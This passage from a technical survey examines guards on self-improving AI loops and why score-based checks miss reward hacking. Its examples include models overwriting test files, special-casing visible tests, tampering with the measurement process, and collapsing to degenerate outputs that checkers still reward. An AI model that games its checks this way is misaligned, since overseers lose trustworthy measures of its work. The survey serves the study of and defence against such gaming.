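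With q = 0.30 and ε = 0.10, the formal guarantee is that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates will lower true performance by ten points or more. The measured results were much better. Gao and colleagues ran 30-round loops on three benchmarks with two models, and judged the updates on 300 separate tasks. On average, 45.59% of the updates that the usual rule accepted brought no improvement, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The largest fall in true performance during a run averaged 5.0 points under the usual rule and 0.05 under TRUST. TRUST had the highest final gain in four of the six settings, and the usual rule did in the other two.

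In the same experiments, the loops made almost no progress under two older rules that limit the chance of even one false acceptance. One rule never accepted an update, and the other accepted three across all the runs. The loops had only 200 validation tasks, far fewer than Sun and colleagues used.

### What an average hides

Even a perfectly measured average can hide losses. The ratchet in *CoTrace* lets new successes offset broken tasks, even if some users relied on those tasks. By contrast, Feng and colleagues' rule for repairing checks forbids any loss.

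Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, chose a position between those two. They guard an agent whose written instructions, called a skill document, change from round to round. The current and edited documents face the same validation tasks, and the guard then decides in four steps:

1. Count the wins, w, which are tasks that only the edited version solves, and the regressions, l, which are tasks that only the current version solves.
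2. Compute the weighted gain w − λl, where λ is at least 1, and reject the edit unless the result is positive. With λ = 2, each broken task cancels two repaired ones.
3. Test whether luck could explain the record, and reject the edit unless the resulting probability is below a chosen level.
4. Divide l by the number of tasks that the current version solves, and reject the edit if this share exceeds a cap.

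The test in step 3 looks only at the w + l tasks on which the versions differ. If the weighted gain is truly zero, each of these tasks is a win with probability λ/(1 + λ). The test computes the probability of at least w wins under that assumption:

p = P(X ≥ w), where X follows a binomial distribution with w + l trials and success probability λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, every trial is a fair coin toss. Five wins and three regressions give p = (56 + 28 + 8 + 1)/256 = 93/256, or about 0.36, so the edit fails at the usual 0.05 level. Eight wins and no regressions give p = 1/256, or about 0.004, so the edit passes. The result depends on the number of regressions as well as the net gain. An edit with 48 wins and 40 regressions also gains eight tasks, but it fails because its p is about 0.23.

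A higher λ makes the test stricter about regressions. Seven wins and one regression pass with λ = 1, where p is about 0.035, but fail with λ = 2, where p is about 0.20. The cap is useful for edits that fix many tasks but also break many. Forty wins and 15 regressions pass the test easily with λ = 1, but if the current version solved 60 tasks, the edit has broken a quarter of them, and a cap of 10% would block it.

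Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with the plain average rule on five benchmarks and four models, using the same method to propose edits and the same budget. SAGE lowered the regression rate, the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks, in 19 of the 20 combinations and matched the plain rule in the other. With DeepSeek-V4, the rate was 36.5% under the plain rule and 0% under SAGE on LiveMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 42.8% and 0% on OfficeQA, which tests answers drawn from business documents. The difference was small where the plain rule had broken few solved tasks, as on the question-answering benchmark SearchQA, where SAGE lowered the rate from 4.8% to 3.7%.

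SAGE also had the higher final score in all 20 combinations, by 8.73 points on average. Comparing versions task by task accounted for 6.20 of those points, and the statistical test added the rest. On LiveMath with DeepSeek-V4, SAGE scored 48.78 instead of 34.15.

A guard that rejects every edit has a regression rate of 0%, so that rate is less impressive if the guard accepts very few edits. Wang and colleagues report neither the number of accepted edits nor the scores of the starting documents, so their results show that SAGE ended ahead of the plain rule but not how much the agents improved. As in PACE, the error limit applies to each comparison separately, although the loop reuses its validation tasks. Every broken task also counts the same, so 40 wins can outweigh three regressions even if those three tasks matter most to users.

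### When a score comes too early

All these tests evaluate an update by the system's performance immediately afterwards. In self-training, the updated model also produces the data for the next round, so an update can affect what the model learns later. *Third Eye* (Dutta, Padala and colleagues, 2026) measured this delayed effect in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

In each of 64 runs, Dutta and colleagues had a model retry mathematics or coding problems it had failed, and used an automatic check to keep only correct solutions. They trained three candidates, each on two of these solutions. Each candidate then generated new solutions and trained again, in three separate repetitions. The researchers chose the best candidate on one set of questions and scored it on another. Their measure was the average change in accuracy across the practised kind of problem, less familiar problems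 and general knowledge.

Averaged across Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy was 0.02 points above the original models' after the chosen update and 1.76 points below it after the next one. Nearly all the decline came from the Llama model, which went from +0.28 to −3.16 points, while the Qwen model barely changed. Of nine Llama runs that showed a gain after the first update, seven showed a loss after the second. Two other models were already about 3.4 points worse after the first update and then declined further. The result for the fifth model was inconclusive.

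The first score was neutral partly because the best of three candidates was chosen. The three averaged 0.69 points below the original model, so training had already done some damage. The later decline was mostly in mathematics and coding, which the training was meant to improve. A guard that measured only general knowledge would have missed most of it. Formatting may account for part of the decline, because the share of Llama's school mathematics answers without a readable number rose from 4.5% to 10.2%.

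A ratchet that tested the second update separately could reject it and keep the first. But it would have accepted the first without any sign that further training would go badly. Iacob and colleagues' ranking of versions by their descendants addresses the reverse case, an edit that helps only later.

Dutta and colleagues did not find the cause of the second decline. It may not depend on the first update, because applying the same training to the original model also produced a small, statistically unclear loss. Training for 50 steps on two examples could be a poor method. They also tried a guard that required a gain on the practised problems and no loss on the other two measures. It accepted about 22% of the chosen updates, and the results were no better than leaving the model unchanged.

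### What a real gain leaves open

Better statistics can show that a gain in the score is real, but not that the score measures the right thing. Shawn notes that PACE cannot certify improvements that its evaluation tasks do not capture. It also cannot detect harm that those tasks miss.

Suppose a coding model learns to overwrite its test file and now passes eight tasks that the previous version failed, with no regressions. SAGE's test gives p = 0.004 and PACE's stake reaches 25.6. Both results count as strong evidence of improvement, and more tasks would strengthen it because the trick works on them too. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) found that larger test batches can also let a guard approve the removal of more safeguards. Sun and colleagues prove a guarantee for a whole run, but it concerns the expected score on the underlying tasks, which overwriting the test file does raise.

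## Why a guard on one score cannot see exploitation that preserves it

Overwriting a test file is a crude way to raise a score without improving a system. Subtler exploits can do the same thing gradually. Suppose a coding model has two ways of responding to a task. An honest solution passes 70% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones. A special-cased solution recognises the visible tests and returns stored answers, so it passes all of them but only 10% of the hidden tests. If the model special-cases a share p of its tasks, its average scores are:

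- visible score = 0.7(1 − p) + 1.0p = 0.7 + 0.3p
- hidden score = 0.7(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.7 − 0.6p

A ratchet on the visible score accepts every update that raises p, the share of tasks the model special-cases. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, the visible score rises from 0.70 to 0.85 and the hidden score falls from 0.70 to 0.40. At p = 1, the visible score is 1.0 and the hidden score is 0.1. The ratchet also rejects updates that reduce special-casing, because they lower the visible score. To replace the current version, a version that special-cases no tasks must pass 85% of the visible tests when p is 0.5 and all of them when p is 1.

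The general argument has four steps:

1. The guard's verdict depends only on the guarded score.
2. Some update within the loop's reach keeps or raises that score and lowers the true objective.
3. The guard therefore accepts that update if the loop proposes it.
4. Optimising the score makes the loop more likely to propose such updates.

Step 3 follows from the two before it. The other three are claims about real systems, and each can fail under some conditions.

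### What the verdict depends on

A ratchet has to treat two candidates with the same visible score alike. Suppose a real bug fix raises both the visible and the hidden score to 0.85, while special-casing half the tasks gives a visible score of 0.85 but a hidden score of 0.40. Whatever minimum the ratchet uses, it must accept both changes or reject both.

More detail from the same tests does not help here, because the special-cased version passes every visible test that the honest version passed. It therefore satisfies even a rule that forbids losing a single task. A significance test does not help either, because it still accepts real gains in the score, as So and colleagues also found.

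Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a broader version of this claim for reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. They call an accepted but incorrect response a hack, and assume the checker never rejects a correct response. They then imagine a monitor that can see the whole training record, including every prompt, response and verdict, as well as the model's weights and gradients.

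The proof compares two possible worlds. In one, every response the checker accepts is correct. In the other, some accepted responses are wrong, but the checker gives the same verdicts. Training uses only the verdicts, so it produces the same records in both worlds, apart from random variation. Any monitor that uses only those records will raise an alarm equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

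Knowing that hacks exist is not enough to identify them. For any accepted response, there is a possible set of correct answers under which the monitor mislabels it at least half the time. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without reducing correct responses. If the hacks and the correct responses swapped labels, the record would be the same, but the correction would suppress the correct responses.

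*STAR-GRPO* (2026) proves a similar result for numerical rewards. For any set of observed rewards, it constructs one case in which all of them are accurate and another in which all are B points too high. Clipping extreme rewards, taking medians or rescaling cannot distinguish the two cases, because the observed rewards are the same in both.

These proofs rule out guarantees that hold whatever the correct answers are. They even allow for the possibility that a lookup table is a correct compiler. A programmer who reads the code can see that it isn't, but does so using knowledge that the checker's verdicts do not contain. Moya and colleagues add such knowledge through audits, which reveal whether particular accepted responses are correct. A second score can also add it if the exploit changes that score.

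### Why harmful updates exist

Skalse and colleagues explain why almost any imperfect proxy allows harmful updates. Their theorem uses occupancy measures, which they call visit counts. A policy's occupancy measure F(s, a) records how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. The expected return is then a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a), over all states s and actions a.

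Each policy is thus a point in a space with one axis for every pair of state and action. A reward function defines a direction in that space, and a policy's return measures how far the policy lies in that direction. If one reward points north and another points east, a step north-west raises the return under the first and lowers it under the second. If they point north and slightly east of north, a step almost due west but a little north still raises one return and lowers the other. Two returns rise and fall together on every step only if their rewards point in the same direction.

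The theorem applies to any set of policies that includes all small variations on at least one of its members. The set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, is one example. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it is trivial (it gives every policy the same value) or equivalent to the true reward (it ranks all the policies the same way).

The requirement is much stricter when policies can choose at random, because a proxy can rank individual solutions correctly and still misrank mixtures of them. Suppose three solutions, A, B and C, have true values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a proxy scores them 1, 0.9 and 0. The proxy ranks the three correctly. A policy that chooses A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time averages 0.6 on both measures, but if it switches to always choosing B, the proxy rises to 0.9 and the true value falls to 0.5. To rank every mixture correctly,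 the proxy would have to score B exactly halfway between A and C.

Skalse and colleagues prove the same result even when the policies are restricted to those within any fixed margin of the best return, or to those that nearly always take the same action in each state. The result still holds because both sets allow small variations in the policy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives another proof, based on gradients. At each policy, the proxy and the true return each have a direction of change that raises them fastest. Unless these two directions agree throughout the set, a small step from some policy raises one return and lowers the other. A harmful update can therefore be as small as an ordinary training step.

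The theorem shows that such a step exists, but not that it does much damage or that training will find it. The theorem also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, which training on the proxy would probably never reach. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing agent that happens to solve climate change. They call their definition arguably too strict.

### Restricting what the system can do

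If the theorem depends on having so many policies, a designer might allow fewer. Skalse and colleagues proved a more encouraging result for finite sets of policies, where every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Their original statement required only that at least two of the policies have different visit counts.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed that this condition is too weak. The visit counts must also not all lie on a single line. The simplest counterexample has two policies. Any second reward ranks them the same way (equivalent), ranks them the opposite way (hackable), or ties them (trivial). The same holds for any number of policies whose visit counts lie on a line. This small correction leaves the wider conclusions of the 2022 paper intact.

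The special-casing example is one such case. Changing p moves the model along a line between the honest solution and the special-cased one. A proxy that scores the two ends differently must therefore rank either every pair of points on the line correctly or every pair incorrectly, and the visible score ranks every pair incorrectly.

Even when a safe proxy exists, the designer has to find it. Suppose the cleaning robot earns one point for each room it cleans. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, this proxy is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single room. But if the kitchen is worth 3, switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises the robot's score from 1 to 2 while the true value falls from 3 to 2.5. To rule this out, the designer would need to know the room values that the proxy was supposed to replace.

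A more practical approach is to remove particular exploits. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an agent with no access to cached answers cannot copy them, however much the score would reward it, and proves that removing policies can never increase the largest possible gap between proxy and true value. But this approach protects only against exploits the designer has thought of. An agent can build a lookup table out of ordinary code, and a ban broad enough to prevent that might rule out useful programs too.

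### A run in which every accepted update is harmful

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues is about pairs of policies, but a guard makes a series of decisions. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a whole run in which each update raises the guarded score and lowers the true one. The true score counts the tasks that a program eventually solves, and the guarded score counts those it solves within a time limit T.

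Take ten tasks, numbered 0 to 9, and six programs, numbered 0 to 5. Program i behaves as follows:

- On tasks numbered below i, it gives the right answer at once.
- On tasks i to 9 − i, it waits until the time limit has passed and then gives the right answer.
- On the last i tasks, it gives a wrong answer.

| Program | Fast and right | Slow and right | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
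| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The proof is by counting. Program i gives i fast correct answers and 10 − 2i slow correct ones, so its timed score is i and its true score is i + (10 − 2i) = 10 − i. A ratchet accepts all five updates because each one raises the timed score by one. Over those updates, the timed score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. The same construction works for any even number of tasks.

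None of the programs acts as an adversary by inspecting the guard or reacting to its decisions. Each update makes one slow success fast and turns another into a failure. A stricter rule on the same score would not help, because every program passes all the timed tasks that the previous one passed.

Comparing the two scores at the end would not reveal the damage either. Both are 5 for the last program, so the gap between visible and hidden results that Zhao and colleagues use to measure hacking would be zero. The timed score became more accurate as the system got worse, because ten real successes were missing from it at the start. To detect the damage, a developer would have to compare the final program's true score with the starting program's.

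These programs are artificial, and the proof doesn't show how often real systems follow such a path. But a loop that scores agents under a timeout could plausibly reward them for skipping slow checks that some tasks need. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for each round and occasionally retesting with a longer one. The loss shows up once the longer limit covers the waiting time. They leave open how fast the damage could grow if the system learned when to expect the longer tests.

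### Choosing a better score

The longer time limit is an example of a natural reply to the whole argument, which is to guard a better score. To see how much this helps, define the gap as the score minus the true objective, with both on the same scale. Then:

change in true objective = change in score − change in gap.

An update that raises the score therefore does harm exactly when the gap grows by more than the score. In the special-casing example, the gap is 0.9p and grows three times as fast as the visible score.

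If the score is always within B of the true objective for every version of the system the loop can reach, a ratchet limits the total fall in the true objective to 2B, however many updates it accepts. With B at 5 points, the system can never end up more than 10 points below where it started. But the score must be this accurate even for the strange versions that optimisation might find. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

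Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic guard can calculate the true objective for all possible programs. More precisely, no procedure that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their proof builds a candidate that runs the guard on itself. The candidate fails its task if the guard would accept it and succeeds if the guard would reject it, so the guard is wrong either way.

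The result also holds for procedures that search a stream of proposals for any improvement, and for guards that decide partly at random with an error rate of at most one third. Keeping the guard's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

These theorems concern the worst case over all programs, so they don't show that ordinary guards often fail. They also allow for cautious guards, such as one that accepts an update only with a formal proof of improvement. That guard never accepts a bad update, but it rejects infinitely many good ones. The theorems don't cover human reviewers.

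Fixed limits on running time and the number of proposals remove the impossibility. The guard can then run every candidate up to the limit, and a candidate that tried to run the guard inside itself would run out of time. But the resulting guarantee covers only the score under those limits, and the run of ten tasks satisfies it completely.

### How the guarded score relates to training

How easily a harmful update passes depends on what the loop optimises and whether the system can interfere with the measurement.

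When the guarded score is the training reward, training pushes up the same number that the guard checks. Moya and colleagues study an idealised form of training that follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. In that setting the expected reward can never fall, so a ratchet on it would never reject a step. Real training is noisier, so the guard can still undo a step that lowers the reward, but it adds no evidence about whether a rise in reward reflects real improvement.

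A separate score can add such evidence. If training uses the visible tests and the guard uses the hidden ones, the guard rejects the first increase in p. But a separate score helps only with exploits that lower it. A guard based on a general-knowledge quiz would probably miss special-casing, because the model's quiz answers have little to do with how it writes code. Hidden tests also miss some problems, such as security flaws that no test covers.

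A separate score also becomes less independent over a long run. The guard removes exploits that lower its score, so the versions that survive tend to contain problems the score misses. A system that proposes changes may also learn what the guard rewards. Moser and colleagues list several ways this can happen, including direct queries to the guard, records of which proposals it accepted, and leaked reviewer comments.

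Tampering is worse because it can make the score independent of the work. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking in which the agent corrupts the process that produces the reward. Once a model has overwritten its test file and scored 1.0, a later version that submits an empty program will also score 1.0, and a ratchet that accepts ties will accept it. The ratchet would also reject a version that restored the original tests, because an honest solution would score only 0.7 on them. Running the tests where the model cannot change them prevents this, but the model can still exploit whatever the tests omit.

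### Why optimisation finds harmful updates

Optimisation searches for whatever raises the score, so a guard on that score is less likely to work well in practice than it might be if harmful updates were rare and proposals were random. Wahi illustrates this with a model that can produce five outputs. The proxy is roughly right about the three common ones but overrates the two rare ones. The rarest appears 0.5% of the time and has a true value of 0.1, but the proxy gives it 1.0.

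Suppose the system draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Wahi's probabilities and scores give these averages:

| Outputs drawn | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Selecting from eight draws mostly finds good outputs, but selecting from 1,000 almost always finds the rare output that the proxy overrates most. A ratchet on the proxy would accept each increase in the number of draws, including those that undo all the earlier progress.

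According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), whether this reversal occurs depends on how common extreme errors in the proxy are compared with extreme true quality. As large errors become more common, stronger selection first stops helping and then lowers the expected true value. Wahi notes that a proxy equal to the true value plus a constant ranks every output correctly, so no amount of selection on it does systematic harm.

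Something similar can happen when training changes a model's weights. Suppose a checker accepts 60% of a model's responses and a tenth of the accepted responses are hacks, so 54% of all responses are correct. After more training, the checker accepts 70%, but three tenths of those are hacks. The reward has risen by 10 points, while correct responses have fallen to 49%.

Moya and colleagues give the exact condition for this in their idealised model. Let a be the share of responses that the checker accepts, and h the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Correct responses then make up a(1 − h) of the total. Reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if, at some moment,

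a · (rate of change of h) > (1 − h) · (rate of change of a).

The left side is the correctness lost as hacks displace correct answers among the accepted responses, and the right side is the correctness gained as the checker accepts more responses.

They also identify two effects that determine whether h grows, hack bias and leakage. Hacks earn reward, so training reinforces them in proportion to their share of accepted responses. This hack bias always favours hacks and tends to strengthen as they become more common. Leakage occurs when changes that make correct responses more likely relative to rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses, or the reverse.

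Training can favour honest solutions over hacks. A simple example is a model with three possible responses (one correct, one a hack and one that the checker rejects) and a separately adjustable weight for each. For this model, the formula of Moya and colleagues implies that training increases the hacked share only if hacks already make up more than half of the accepted responses, and reduces it if they make up less. A neural network uses the same weights for many responses, so its threshold could be higher or lower. Optimisation therefore makes exploits more likely under common conditions but not in every case, and experiments are needed to measure how often it does so.

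### Correlation with the goal

Developers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in ordinary use. Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this as a correlation r between the proxy and the true reward, measured over the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as typical human driving. They call a proxy correlated if r is above zero, and say that reward hacking occurs when optimising a correlated proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

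In one traffic simulator, a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is shorter total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. A policy trained on average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while cars on the ramps stood still. Its commute times were about 25 times as bad as the base policy's. The correlation between speed and commute time came from situations in which cars rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely.

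Correlation gives a guarantee only with a limit on how far behaviour moves from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this movement with the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy takes each action in each state. The divergence is the average ratio of the new policy's frequency to the base policy's, weighted by how often the new policy takes each action in each state, minus 1. It is 0 for identical policies and grows quickly when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely did.

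Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpened the original bound by working out the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. If the proxy return rises by g, the change in true return is at least

r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²),

where χ² is the divergence, and each return is in units of its own reward's standard deviation under the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the result depends heavily on the distance. At a divergence of 2, the true return must rise by at least 0.2. At 5 it could fall by 0.4, and at 10 by 1.0. A ratchet that starts from the base policy would accept the update in all three cases, because it checks only that g is not negative.

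Both versions of the bound guarantee an improvement only when the proxy gain g exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²). For a proxy gain of 1, the divergence must be below 2.8 if the correlation is 0.8, and below about 50 if it is 0.99. Even the higher limit is easy to exceed, since a policy reaches it by raising one behaviour from 1% to just over 70% of its activity.

The guarantee also assumes that the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does, and new exploits often break this assumption. The correlation gives no information about situations that the base policy never reaches, where Liu and colleagues note that the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Estimating r also requires some measurements of the true reward, at least on the base policy's behaviour.

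### Staying close to a trusted policy

Language model developers already limit how far a model moves during training on human preferences, usually by penalizing the KL divergence between the new model's responses and the old model's. Limiting action probabilities is equivalent to limiting occupancy for single responses, but the two can differ greatly over many steps. Using a simulator that controls insulin for diabetic patients, Laidlaw and colleagues show that a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can stay close to the base policy's action probabilities but move patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee a minimum true return.

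Their experiments support limiting occupancy instead. In the traffic simulator, a chi-squared penalty on occupancy cut commute times to about half those of the base policy. In the insulin and pandemic simulators, the same kind of penalty improved on the base policy, while the corresponding penalty on action probabilities did not. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer could identify only by measuring the true reward.

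A distance limit can also strengthen a ratchet. Wahi shows that if the proxy's error on individual outputs stays within a range of width M, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is d, then the gap between the average proxy score and the average true value changes by at most M√(d/2). An update that doesn't lower the average proxy score below its starting level can therefore reduce the average true value by at most that amount. For a pass-or-fail checker that never rejects correct work, M is 1, so at a divergence of 0.02 the average true value can fall by at most 10 percentage points. As with a tolerance, the distance must be measured from a fixed starting point, not from the last accepted version.

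Suppose the starting model in the special-casing example already special-cases 1% of its tasks. Limiting the KL divergence from that model to 0.04 keeps the share at or below about 5%, which keeps the hidden score at 0.67 or higher. But the limit restricts good changes as much as bad ones. If the starting model uses a better algorithm on 1% of its tasks, the same limit keeps the trained model from using that algorithm on more than about 5%.

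A policy close to the starting model is not always safer than a distant one. In another version of Wahi's five-output example, the proxy overrates an output that has a true value of zero and that the model already produces half the time. Sampling two outputs and keeping the one the proxy scores higher raises the proxy score from 0.75 to 0.85 but lowers the true value from 0.31 to 0.18. Because the starting model often produces this output, optimisation can exploit the flaw with little change to the policy.

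When a system rewrites its own prompts, limiting the size of each edit does not limit how much its behaviour changes. Wahi points out that one line of instructions can change a model's responses substantially, while a long addition may have little effect. He describes a prompt change that raised the share of written explanations a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, with no improvement in how precisely the system identified defects. To use the KL bound, a developer would have to measure how much the responses changed rather than how much the prompt did.

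## Experiments on trained models: which scores would have raised the alarm

Experiments on reward hacking usually track both the training reward and an independent measure of quality, and continue training after the two diverge. Few include a guard, but their published curves contain the scores a guard would have used, so a reader can work out which checkpoint it would have rejected first. For a ratchet, this is the first checkpoint that scores below the best earlier one. The curves can't show what would have happened next, because the rejection would have returned the run to an earlier version and changed the rest of training.

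In an early experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models to predict its ratings, then optimised a language model against each small one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. When the system drew many responses and kept the one the small model scored highest, the large model's score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and α and β are fitted constants. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β). A ratchet on the large model's score would have stopped the optimisation near the peak, but in ordinary training developers have no inexpensive score that they can treat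 as the truth.

### Majority votes as the reward

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without giving it any correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one, and 0 otherwise. This reward is a reasonable proxy for correctness at first, because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

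Training on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, at first roughly doubled the model's accuracy on three separate competition sets. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed while the reward suddenly jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with the number 1, surrounded by incoherent text. This earns the maximum reward on any problem, because when all 32 solutions give the same answer, all 32 match the majority.

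A ratchet on the reward would have allowed the collapse and then blocked any recovery, because honest attempts at hard problems agree with each other less often and so earn a lower reward. A ratchet on accuracy would have stopped the run near its peak, and it would have needed few labeled problems. Shafayat and colleagues found that labels for 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, were enough to pick a stopping point close to the best one for every test set.

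The KL divergence from the original model also rose sharply when accuracy collapsed. A cap on it might have raised the alarm without any labels, but only if the developer knew where to set it. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, the divergence rose slightly higher than in training with correct answers, yet accuracy held up through three passes over the data. An unusually high reward is not a clearer warning, because on the easy problems the reward quickly settled at around 0.9 with no loss of accuracy.

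The exploit depends on a reference answer that changes with the model. In another experiment, Shafayat and colleagues collected the original model's majority answers once and kept them fixed. Training then stayed stable and reached similar accuracy. A model that answered 1 to everything would match few of the fixed answers, so agreement with them could guard against this collapse, even though many of them are wrong.

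### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question, using a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words but ignored correctness. They told the model to end each response with its answer. They also scored how lawyerly each response looked, but did not use this score in training. The table gives results on 320 other questions, along with the result of a ratchet that compares the final model with the original.

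| Score | Before training | After training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyerly appearance | 0.836 | 0.982 | accept |
| Accuracy, counting a missing answer as wrong | 0.500 | 0.072 | reject |
| Accuracy on answered questions only | 0.556 | 0.657 | accept |
| Correct answers minus wrong ones, as a share of all questions | 0.10 | 0.035 | reject, narrowly |
| Share of responses that contain an answer | 0.900 | 0.109 | reject |

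Accuracy fell by 0.43 because the model stopped giving answers. Responses had a limit of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and their average length grew from 136 tokens near the start to 250 in the second half of training. Since the answer came last, long responses often hit the limit before reaching it. The model may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer, but Sahoo and Shenk could not separate this from the effect of the limit. They ran the experiment only once.

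The three scores in the middle of the table use the same responses and the same answer key, yet they would have led to different decisions. The first counts a missing answer as wrong, so it shows the full damage. The second excludes missing answers, so after training it is based on only about 35 responses. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the second score moved in the opposite direction and fell from 54% to 20%, which was one correct answer out of five.

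The third score, which Sahoo and Shenk call the "true reward", gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The original model was right only slightly more often than it was wrong, so its score of 0.10 was already close to the 0 that a model gets by never answering. The final model scored 0.035, a drop about the size of the sampling error on 320 questions. A guard with even a small tolerance would have accepted it.

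Accuracy would have raised the alarm early. On the set of 84 questions, it was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. A strict ratchet would have rejected the checkpoint at step 30, though a difference of five questions could easily be luck. A ratchet with a tolerance of ten points would have rejected the checkpoint at step 45, within the first tenth of the 476 training steps. Over the same three checkpoints, the score for lawyerly appearance rose from 0.890 to 0.937.

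The share of responses with an answer would have been the easiest useful guard to run, since a program can check for an answer without any legal knowledge. More elaborate checks did worse. Sahoo and Shenk designed the appearance score to detect this kind of hacking, but it depends mostly on length, which also raised the reward. Anyone who read the score as a measure of quality would have seen steady progress. They also tested whether citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names they extracted from the trained model's responses passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times.

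### Rewards for each step of reasoning

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, and developers hope this makes faulty reasoning harder to reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used two such models to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. The first, from Skywork, estimates how likely a solution is to succeed, and the reward was its estimate at the last step. The second, from Qwen, checks each step for mistakes, and the reward was the score of the worst step.

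With the Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to write a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which has no mistakes because it includes no mathematics.

Accuracy would have been a poor guard in both runs because it had almost no room to fall. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so 3% is about one problem. A ratchet that accepts ties can't reject anything while the best score is zero, and if the best score is one problem, bad luck on that problem is enough to trigger it. Accuracy on easier problems would have been a better guard, because the score of a model that solves 60% of them can fall a long way if it starts writing one-sentence responses. We don't know whether the Skywork run would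 also have damaged performance on easier problems.

Tiwari and colleagues then tested how much of the Skywork reward depended on style. They reworded the trained model's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the original model, 0.641 for the trained model and 0.472 for the trained model's reworded solutions. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% may not reflect better reasoning, given how few of the training problems the model solved. A guard that scored reworded solutions would still have accepted the trained model, because 0.472 is above the original model's 0.246.

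Testing the reward model before training would have given little warning. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions, the score from a larger version of the Skywork model changed by only 0.02 on average. Training had led the small model to phrasing that raised the reward far more than these rewordings did.

### Rubrics with weak and strong judges

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single correct answer to check. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have an AI judge decide whether a response meets each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions. For each subject, they did one training run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. As an independent measure, a panel of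 three stronger models applied the same rubrics, and all three had to agree on each criterion.

In all four runs, the training judge's score peaked at or just before the last checkpoint, so a ratchet on that score would have detected no lasting decline. The panel's score also peaked near the end in the runs with a strong judge, but with a weak judge it peaked in the middle of training and then slipped.

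The table shows selected checkpoints on a 100-point scale. HealthBench is a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

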